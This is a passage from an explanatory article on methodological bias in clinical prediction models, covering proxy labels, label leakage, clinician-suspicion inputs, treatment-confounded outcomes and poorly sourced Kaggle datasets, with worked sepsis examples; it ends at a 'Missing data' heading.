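# Methodological biases in machine learning for health care: unsuitable training data, mismatched distributions and weak validation

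## How clinical prediction models are built and scored

A clinical prediction model is a rule, learned from past patients' records, that estimates whether a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to test, treat, refer or send home. For example, PREDICT estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years, and QR4 estimates the chance that a person will have a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within ten years. Some models are formulas short enough to work out by hand. Others are machine-learning models that take in whole images or long health records and contain millions of adjustable numbers. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising studies of prediction models, treats any strict division between the two as a false dichotomy.

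Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19. Very few clinical prediction models reach routine care. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* lists FRAX, for fractures, and QRISK3, for cardiovascular disease, among the exceptions. Collins and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to evaluation, because researchers often have not properly tested a model on the kind of patients it is intended for. A model can score well in the study that introduces it and still fail in clinical use because its training data were unsuitable, the statistics of those data differ from those of the patients it is used on, or the test could not have revealed the fault.

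### From patient records to an alert

In an invented example, a hospital wants earlier warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on its general wards. Its developers gather the records of 20,000 past admissions and decide that the model will make its prediction six hours after a patient arrives on the ward. For each admission, they extract what the staff knew at that time: age, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and white-cell count. These are the inputs, which statisticians call "predictors" and engineers call "features". The developers then give each admission a label, which is 1 if the record shows that a doctor diagnosed sepsis in the next 24 hours and 0 if not. The model has to learn to predict this label.

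A simple model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, which represents the patient's risk. The weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them to bring the scores closer to the labels. A loss function measures how far off each score is. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the squared difference as an example. With that loss function, a score of 0.2 has a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the patient went on to develop sepsis and 0.2² = 0.04 if not. The computer searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over the training patients. A neural network has far more weights and a more complicated formula, but it is trained on the same principle.

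The developers then freeze the weights and connect the model to the hospital's record system. Six hours after a new patient reaches the ward, the software collects the same six inputs and computes a score. Someone has to choose the score at which staff should act, because training does not set this threshold. The choice is a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting for each case caught. If the hospital sets the threshold at 0.3, a patient who scores 0.5 sets off an alert, and a nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor, who may order blood cultures and antibiotics. A patient who scores 0.1 does not set off an alert.

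### Training, tuning and test data

A model's error on the patients it learned from is an optimistic estimate of its error on other patients, "sometimes wildly" so, according to Dockès and colleagues. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training data that will not recur in new patients. Developers therefore hold some patients back. Of the 20,000 admissions, 12,000 might form the training set. Developers might use another 4,000 to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. The last 4,000 form the test set, which developers do not use until the model is finished. When patients are scarce, developers often use cross-validation, which rotates these roles among parts of the data.

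Engineers call the middle set, which is used for tuning, the "validation set". Clinicians and medical statisticians use "validation" to mean testing the finished model, so the same word covers two steps that should be kept separate. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. A reported "95% accuracy in validation" may therefore be the result of a genuine test or the figure that the developers tuned the model to maximise.

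Regulators do not agree on what "validation" means. The European Union's AI Act defines validation data as data used for tuning, as engineers would expect (European Commission, *Article 3*). The US Food and Drug Administration uses the word for confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, according to a report on the agency's January 2025 draft guidance by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction models, uses "evaluation" instead.

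"Tuning set" is the safest name for the middle portion. The clinical terms "internal validation" and "external validation" are too well established to avoid. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, while external validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another place, period or setting. The 4,000 held-back admissions allow only internal validation. A good result on them shows only that "similar data can obtain similar results" (*Data mining in clinical big data*).

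### Scoring the model on 1,000 patients

In this example, the finished model scores 1,000 new patients, of whom 100 later develop sepsis, so the prevalence (the share of patients with the condition) is 10%. The model gives only three different scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score (predicted risk) | Patients | Sepsis | No sepsis | Observed risk | Alert at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
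| 0.50 | 150 | 63 | 87 | 42% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% | No |
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 588 | 2% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 150 alerts |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it is 63 out of 100, or 63%, so the model misses the other 37 septic patients. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Here it is 813 (225 + 588) out of 900, or about 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 63 out of 150, or 42%. The PPV matters most to the nurse who answers the alerts, because it means that more than half of them are false.

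All of these numbers change with the threshold. At 0.05, the model would flag 400 patients and identify 88 of the 100 cases, but specificity would drop to 65% (588 out of 900) and the PPV to 22% (88 out of 400).

The AUROC, also called the c statistic, measures how well a model ranks patients, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The septic patient has the higher score in 63 × 813 + 25 × 588 = 65,919 of them. The two scores are equal in another 18,162 pairs, and by convention each tie counts as half, which adds 9,081. The AUROC is therefore 75,000 / 90,000, or 0.83.

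A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Halving every score in the table would change every prediction but leave the AUROC at 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which can be checked by comparing the first column with the fifth. The two match exactly in the two lower rows, but in the top row the model predicts 50%, or 75 cases, where 63 occurred. Over the whole group it predicts 75 + 25 + 12 = 112 cases against an actual 100, and the excess comes entirely from the patients it places at highest risk. Collins and colleagues observe that when a model performs worse on new patients, the loss is more likely to be in calibration than in ranking. Each of these measures misses some kinds of error, so no single one is enough to show that a model is sound.

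### Random error and bias

The sensitivity of 63% was measured on only 100 septic patients. Another 100 from the same wards might have given 58% or 70%; the usual margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. This random error shrinks with the square root of the number of septic patients, so a test set a hundred times larger would reduce the margin to about one point.

Collins and colleagues demonstrated this effect by repeatedly drawing samples from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and fitting a model of death within 28 days to each sample. With small samples, the c statistic on the model's own training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the full data. The small-sample values were also too high on average, because ten of the fourteen inputs were pure noise, which the models had fitted. Both the variation and the overestimation shrank as the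 samples grew.

Dockès and colleagues point out that collecting more data from the same sources will not correct a systematic fault in them. Suppose the records behind the invented sepsis model came only from beds with continuous monitoring, where septic patients are sicker and easier to spot, and suppose the model's sensitivity on ordinary wards is 45%. A test on 1,000 monitored patients estimates sensitivity at 63%, give or take nine points. A test on 100,000 of them narrows the margin to one point, but the estimate is still 18 points too high for ordinary wards. The larger study is more misleading because its narrow margin inspires more confidence.

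Bias, in the methodological sense, is this second kind of error, a systematic difference between an estimate and the truth for the target population. The target population is the patients on whom the hospital intends to use the model. The estimate may be the model's prediction for a patient or a study's figure for the model's performance. Moons and colleagues, who apply the term to performance figures, stress that a biased study can make a model look better or worse than it is.

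### Bias and unfairness

In everyday speech, and in much writing about AI, bias means unequal treatment. The review *Bias in AI systems* calls a system biased if at least one widely accepted fairness metric shows a disparity connected with a protected attribute such as race, gender or disability. This differs from statistical bias, because a model could be equally wrong about everyone and still pass such a check. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, note that statistical bias can arise without any prejudice or discriminatory intent. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats unfairness as a legal or ethical judgement about what a systematic error does to one group of patients compared with another.

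Unequal treatment in the past can bias a model's predictions. Drukker and colleagues describe a model whose label is admission to intensive care. If a hospital admits one group of patients less readily than others who are just as ill, its records will show that group as lower-risk. The model learns this pattern and gives new patients from the group lower scores.

Having too few training records from a group can have a similar result, which an average will not show. Suppose that ten of the 100 septic patients in the table belong to a minority that hardly appeared in the training data. The model might catch 60 of the other 90 but only three of these ten. Overall sensitivity is still 63%, but it is 67% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

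### Tested performance and performance in use

The gap between a study and the bedside has a compact mathematical form. Write *f* for the frozen model, *X* for a patient's inputs, *Y* for the outcome and *L* for the loss. Let *P* be the joint distribution of inputs and recorded labels behind the test data, and *Q* the joint distribution of inputs and true outcomes among the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. The expected error under each is

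R(P) = E[L(Y, f(X))] for patients from P

R(Q) = E[L(Y, f(X))] for patients from Q

A study can observe neither. It has *n* test patients and computes their average loss, R̂, as an estimate of R(P). Future patients face R(Q). The difference splits into two parts:

R(Q) − R̂ = [R(Q) − R(P)] + [R(P) − R̂]

In a sound test, the second bracket is random error, which shrinks as *n* grows, but the first bracket does not contain *n*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the first bracket as an extra term beyond ordinary finite-sample error, and concludes that low error on one distribution implies low error on another only if a known relation connects them. A random split cannot supply that relation. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that test data often come from such a split of the training source, whereas the data in use may come from elsewhere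 and may not represent the same population. *CLIFT* (2023), a study of question-answering models for clinical text, adds a further component, the "adaptivity gap", which arises when developers adjust a model to the test set. R̂ is then no longer a fair estimate even of R(P).

The data themselves can be flawed. If staff enter the code for sepsis mainly when a patient has received intensive treatment, the model learns to predict treatment rather than sepsis, and testing the model against the same codes will not reveal the error.

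Even when the labels are sound, the data distribution may differ between training and use in several ways. For example, the hypothetical model's positive predictive value (PPV) falls from 42% to about 6% on a ward where one patient in 100 develops sepsis instead of one in ten, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Faulty validation can hide unsuitable training data or mismatched distributions, and it can also introduce errors. One such error is leakage, as when images of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

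## Defining the prediction and choosing the label

Before opening the data, developers should decide which patients the model is for, when it will make its prediction, what outcome it will predict and how far ahead, and what staff will do with the result. Otherwise, they can easily end up predicting whatever the database stores. A hypothetical sepsis model, for example, could score ward patients six hours after arrival on their risk of being diagnosed with sepsis in the next 24 hours, so that a nurse can examine those at high risk.

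It helps to start from the action the prediction is meant to prompt, because that action limits the other choices. If the action is an examination, it is useful only while antibiotics can still change the course of the illness, so a model that raises its score only once the patient is in shock has failed, even if the score is accurate.

Some recent studies state these choices clearly. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) estimates the probability that a child will develop sepsis in the next 48 hours. *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification* predicts whether patients with heart failure will die in hospital, and makes the prediction 24 hours after admission to intensive care. It excludes shorter stays and uses no input from after that point. Diagnosis codes were used to find patients with heart failure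 in old records, but not as inputs, because the codes might not exist at 24 hours.

The moment of prediction is harder to define when a model scores patients continuously. The Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary warning score built into a widely used US health-record system, produces a new score several times an hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated its second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis began gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Counting every score separately gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%. These lower figures are closer to what a nurse needs to know about the score on the screen at a given moment, while the higher ones describe how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay.

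Making the prediction late in a patient's stay also makes the task easier. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports high AUROCs for predicting death in intensive care when measured on the last 48 hours of each stay, but substantially lower performance over whole stays.

### Proxy labels

Developers often want to predict something that no database contains, such as how much care a patient needs. They then train the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. The first question in the checklist from *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) is whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Wang and colleagues had concerns on this point about all four hospital readmission models they examined. Readmission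 measures the use of care, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek help as well as on illness.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured how much harm a proxy can cause. They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

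The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score showed little racial bias as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

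Spending links the two results. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust within health care. A model that predicts costs accurately has to reproduce this difference, so a better algorithm or a larger dataset with the same label would not have removed it.

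To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome used as the label. Among the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The loss in predictive accuracy was modest, as the top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-condition model.

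The same study reports a larger rise in the Black share of automatic enrolments, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this figure comes from a simulation rather than from relabelling. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

Human review did little to correct the score. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. The chronic-condition label also has a weakness, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients' conditions were less likely to be diagnosed, the true gap in health was wider than the study measured.

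### Imperfect reference standards

Even when a label names the right condition, some patients can be labelled incorrectly. The reference standard is the method used to decide who has the condition, such as a specialist's reading of a scan, a laboratory test or a set of criteria applied to the record. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call unreliable reference standards perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. Specialists in radiology, pathology and clinical examination often disagree about the same case, and a model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's habits as well as the signs of the disease.

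Label errors distort a model's test results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients truly have sepsis, and that a model flags exactly those 100. The hospital checks the model against billing codes, which record sepsis in 70 of the true cases and, wrongly, in 18 of the other 900 patients. The model flagged 70 of the 88 patients coded as having sepsis, so its measured sensitivity is about 80% and its measured PPV is 70%, although it classified every patient correctly. A model that reproduced every error in the codes would score 100% on both measures.

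Cabitza and colleagues recommend several expert readers, a deliberate rule for combining their answers, and post-mortem diagnoses where these exist. They also want developers to represent uncertainty in the label. If two of three radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray, for instance, the label could be 0.67 instead of 1.

Billing codes contain errors that extra readers would not fix, because coders assign the codes for payment. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders may omit diagnoses, exaggerate them or enter a condition that the doctor was only considering. They usually assign codes after discharge, without recording when the doctor made the diagnosis. Criteria based on measurements and treatments can identify cases more accurately. HealthDay's *EHR-Based Definition of Pediatric Sepsis Demonstrates Strong Validity*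 (2026) reports that, in a study of 3.9 million hospital stays, a definition of childhood sepsis based on clinical records was more sensitive than administrative codes and about as specific.

Several such definitions of sepsis are in use, however, and they identify different patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained it on about 250,000 local patient encounters from 2023. In 2024, they ran it silently on 198,494 more, so that its scores could not influence care. They compared the same scores with three definitions: Sepsis-3, which is common in research and was the training label; SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which public health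 officials use for surveillance. The PPVs and lead times below are for alert thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Among the sepsis definitions, SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the best PPV, partly because more than twice as many encounters count as sepsis under it. Two published sepsis models with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 could therefore be equally good models tested against different labels.

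The lead times also depend on how each definition dates the onset of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues dated onset from a culture or antibiotics, which are both clinician actions. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A median warning of 3.4 hours looks late by comparison. The comparison is rough, since the patients were different and the survey covered only people who turned out to have sepsis.

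### Inputs recorded after the prediction moment

Hospital databases store each stay as one complete record, which makes it easy to give a model facts that nobody knew at the time of the prediction. For example, a patient may arrive with abdominal pain, turn out to have appendicitis, go into septic shock and die. The billing codes for that admission list all of these events together, without dates.

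Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well these diagnostic codes alone could "predict" death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. Their models received only the codes from the same admission, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. Three standard methods reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models that had far more information from the same database.

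The weights show that this success depended on information that could not help a doctor on the first day of a stay. In the simplest of the three models, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for a palliative care encounter by 98. Another model gave weight to a scratched cornea, possibly because staff document minor injuries only when a patient is stable.

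Ramadan and colleagues reviewed the 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor that had the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review cannot show how often this mistake occurs with private hospital data, where outsiders have less chance of noticing it.

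Labels such as "present on admission" don't solve the problem of late codes, because coders add them after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to rely on storage time, the moment when an entry reached the record system. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe to use if nobody has revised them since.

### Clinicians' suspicion as an input

Checking when each input was stored does not show whether it reflects a clinician's existing suspicion. For example, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and the order enters the record at once. A model that has learned that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis raises its score and alerts the same doctor. Every input was available in time, but the alert adds little to what the doctor already suspected.

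In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the Epic Sepsis Model's performance came from such moments. They evaluated the original version of the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Records do not show when staff first suspected sepsis, so they used the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign. They then scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

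| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and its PPV was about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis. The middle row shows the usual way to test a sepsis model, but in 84.8% of the sepsis cases staff had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Blood culture orders mattered most, and when the researchers used that order alone as the cut-off, the AUROC was 0.53.

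Some of the fall occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves less information, which makes the task harder. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell more, which fits the view of Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the study, that some of the model's data encode "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*).

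Version 2 did better on the same kind of test by Dutta and colleagues. Its AUROC hardly changed when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, and they concluded that recognition by clinicians made no significant difference. That conclusion fits poorly with their result for lactate orders. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, and in Michigan lactate was the order that most often came first.

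The two studies also covered different patients. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, whereas 68% of the encounters in the later study were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.75 for Sepsis-3, even without a cut-off at an order. Version 2 appears to offer some warning before staff act, but less than its headline figure suggests.

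### Outcomes altered by treatment

Treatment can corrupt the label as well as the inputs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One candidate model, which learned readable rules, predicted that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

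The pattern was real because doctors, knowing that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Prompt, aggressive treatment saved many of them, so the models trained on their recorded outcomes learned to give asthma a negative weight. A hospital that followed such a model would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

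In symbols, the models estimated

P(death | inputs, usual care)

but the decision to admit or send home depended on

P(death | inputs, care at home)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die under usual care, 15% would die if sent home, and 11% of all patients die. The model ranks patients with asthma as safer than average. Among held-back patients from the same hospitals, the death rate for those with asthma is also 5%, because they received usual care too. No accuracy measure calculated on these data can therefore show that the model underestimates the risk of sending patients with asthma home.

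The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they could not see what similar patterns the networks had learned. With logistic regression, they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

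Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data on 14,199 of the project's patients using a newer kind of model that draws a separate risk curve for most inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and doctors could inspect and redraw each curve. The asthma effect appeared again. The model also showed apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause.

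Editing a curve removes a dangerous pattern that someone has noticed, but the corrected risk is an expert's guess because the data contain few patients with asthma who stayed at home. Deleting the asthma input may not fully remove the pattern, because related inputs such as wheezing could carry part of the same signal. Another option is to count intensive care as a bad outcome alongside death, but this mixes how ill patients were with how doctors treated them. An experiment that withheld care from patients with asthma would measure their risk without it directly, but it would be unethical.

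### One patient's timeline

Suppose a 71-year-old woman reaches the ward at 08:00 on a Monday. The hypothetical sepsis model scores her at 14:00, and her label depends on whether a doctor diagnoses sepsis by 14:00 on Tuesday. A year later, the model's developers work from her completed record and must decide which entries the model may use.

| Happened | Stored | Entry | Allowed as an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
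| Previous year | Previous year | Diabetes code from an earlier admission | Yes, if nobody has revised it since |
| Mon 08:10 | Mon 08:15 | Age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure | Yes |
| Mon 11:30 | Mon 13:10 | White-cell count | Yes |
| Mon 13:40 | Mon 14:25 | Breathing rate of 24 | No, stored too late |
| Mon 13:50 | Mon 13:50 | Order for blood culture and lactate | No, reflects a doctor's suspicion |
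| **Mon 14:00** | | **The model makes its prediction** | |
| Mon 14:20 | Mon 15:10 | Lactate result | No |
| Mon 15:30 | Mon 15:30 | First dose of antibiotics | No |
| Mon 19:00 | Mon 19:20 | Doctor diagnoses sepsis | No, this sets the label to 1 |
| Nine days later | After discharge | Billing codes, including septic shock | No |

Developers are most likely to mishandle the breathing rate. The nurse counted it before 14:00 but typed it in afterwards, so software running live at 14:00 would not have had it. Developers who select entries by measurement time would include it and overestimate how well the model could perform on the ward. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that every published model come with a short statement of where each class of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

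The order at 13:50 matters for testing as well as for inputs, because it shows that staff already suspect sepsis in this patient. An alert at 14:00 would add little, so the developers should also report the model's performance without patients like her. Even the white-cell count partly reflects judgement, because someone chose to request it. In the pneumonia data, patients with no recorded blood urea test had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues took this to suggest that doctors rarely ordered the test for people who looked healthy.

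The label depends on how staff treated the patient that afternoon. If the antibiotics had stopped the infection before anyone diagnosed sepsis, her label would be 0, and training on it would teach the model to predict a low risk of sepsis for patients with a similar temperature, heart rate and white-cell count.

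## Checking where the training data came from and whom they represent

Once developers have chosen the prediction and its label, they need data from past patients, and they often use a dataset that other people collected for another purpose. They should check the dataset in this order: provenance, duplicates, implausible values, missing data, the flow of patients from the source into the dataset, and composition compared with the target population. The early checks take little effort, and the later ones are of little use if nobody knows where the dataset came from.

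### Provenance

A dataset's provenance is the documented record of who collected it, from whom, where, when, how and why. *Development and Validation of Prediction Models for Severe Complications* uses data from the Stroke Registry of Northwestern Germany, whose origin is easy to trace. Hospitals have entered adult stroke patients in the registry since 2000, and 155 hospitals belonged to the network at the time of the study. Joining is voluntary, but a hospital must join to have its stroke unit certified, so the registry probably over-represents hospitals with specialised stroke care. Anyone can download the data collection form. From these details, a developer can work out whom the registry misses, such as people who never reached a hospital.

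*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular datasets from Kaggle, a website where users upload data for others to practise and compete on. One is for predicting stroke and the other for predicting diabetes. The researchers checked each dataset against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, and neither met any of them.

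Khusainov (2026) reports in *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*, a Russian-language account of the paper, that the person who uploaded the stroke table warned that its source was private and that people should use it for education, not research. The description of the diabetes table mentions electronic records from several health-care providers, but the uploader refused to name them. The labels are also too vague to tell whether the strokes were blockages or bleeds, or whether the diabetes was type 1 or type 2, although these conditions have different causes and treatments.

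### Duplicates and implausible values

The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 rows and nine columns, and 6,939 of its rows are exact duplicates. Two patients can have identical rows when the columns are few and the values coarsely rounded, so the duplicates are a reason to investigate but not proof of copying. If they are copies, a patient who appears five times counts five times in training, and if copies fall in both the training and test sets, the model is tested on a record it was trained on.

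Other values are hard to explain in any group of real patients. According to Khusainov, the diabetes table contains only 18 combinations of blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over two to three months. Both normally take many values, so 100,000 people should produce far more. Almost 30,000 of the supposed patients have a body mass index (BMI) between 27 and 28. In the stroke table, which has 5,110 rows, ages stop at 82 and the distribution of glucose changes abruptly after a certain patient number. Only 0.3% of its values are missing, nearly all of them BMI, whereas real records have many missing values because the tests were never ordered.

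Duke AI Health (2026) quotes the researchers' stronger early wording, that the data were "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The abstract of the published paper says only that nobody could verify the data's authenticity. Even the weaker statement rules out clinical use, because developers can't tell which patients a model is suited to if they don't know whether the patients in its training data are real.

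Cleaning a public dataset can change how common a disease appears in it. The *Multiclass Diabetes Dataset* omits 174 duplicates found among the 1,000 subjects of an older dataset. It also keeps only 128 of the 690 remaining people with diabetes, which cuts the diabetic share from 84% to roughly half. Someone who downloads the new version without reading its description could mistake that share for a real one.

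### How unverified data spread

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies, most of them on stroke, that built prediction models on the two Kaggle tables. Their authors worked in 32 countries. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations.

Three models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. Another 11 had become computer or phone tools, including two stroke calculators that were still public when the paper appeared. Some claims of clinical use come from the articles themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one article that named a hospital in Indonesia as a future user and another whose authors said they were deploying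 their model in a local heart clinic. These findings don't show how many patients the models affected.

Several articles named an origin for the stroke table, but their accounts conflict. They credited clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, or electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey. The table's own description supports none of these origins.

Publication then made the data look respectable. The models appear in 86 review articles, and Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that this has "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers go back to the original data. One systematic review, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, included ten studies that used Kaggle data, compared with three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. When Gibson and Barnett challenged one article, its corresponding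 author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same dataset.

By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets, according to QUT (2026), the university where Gibson and Barnett work. Kaggle declined to remove the tables. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on users to report the origin of their data, that synthetic data are legitimate there, and that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not for medical evidence. The last point is fair, but a warning that users ignore does little to protect patients. The stroke table was still online in late July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Researchers who posted a preprint that month defended their use of the table as "widely adopted", citing a count of more than 100 articles from the work that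 had exposed it.

That headline referred to a third dataset, a folder of photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. It included George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, often in several copies of the same image. Many of the other faces showed Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve that can look like a stroke. An article in *Scientific Reports* used the folder to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. Barnett told Kaggle that the images were scientific nonsense, but the folder stayed up. He then traced four of them to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and Kaggle took the folder down. *Scientific Reports* retracted the article on 29 June.

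*Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a Kaggle collection of children's faces that its developer took from websites about autism without verifying any diagnosis. More than 90 published papers had used the collection by December 2025.

Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports on more than a dozen papers, some of which may have had no true blood-type labels. The models were trained on several Kaggle collections that all appear to come from one set of fingerprints, and that set contains no blood types. If so, the high accuracy in these papers must come from something other than blood type. A second public dataset may not give an independent test either, since a team that trained on one of these collections and tested on another could have been testing on copies of its training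 images.

### Missing data

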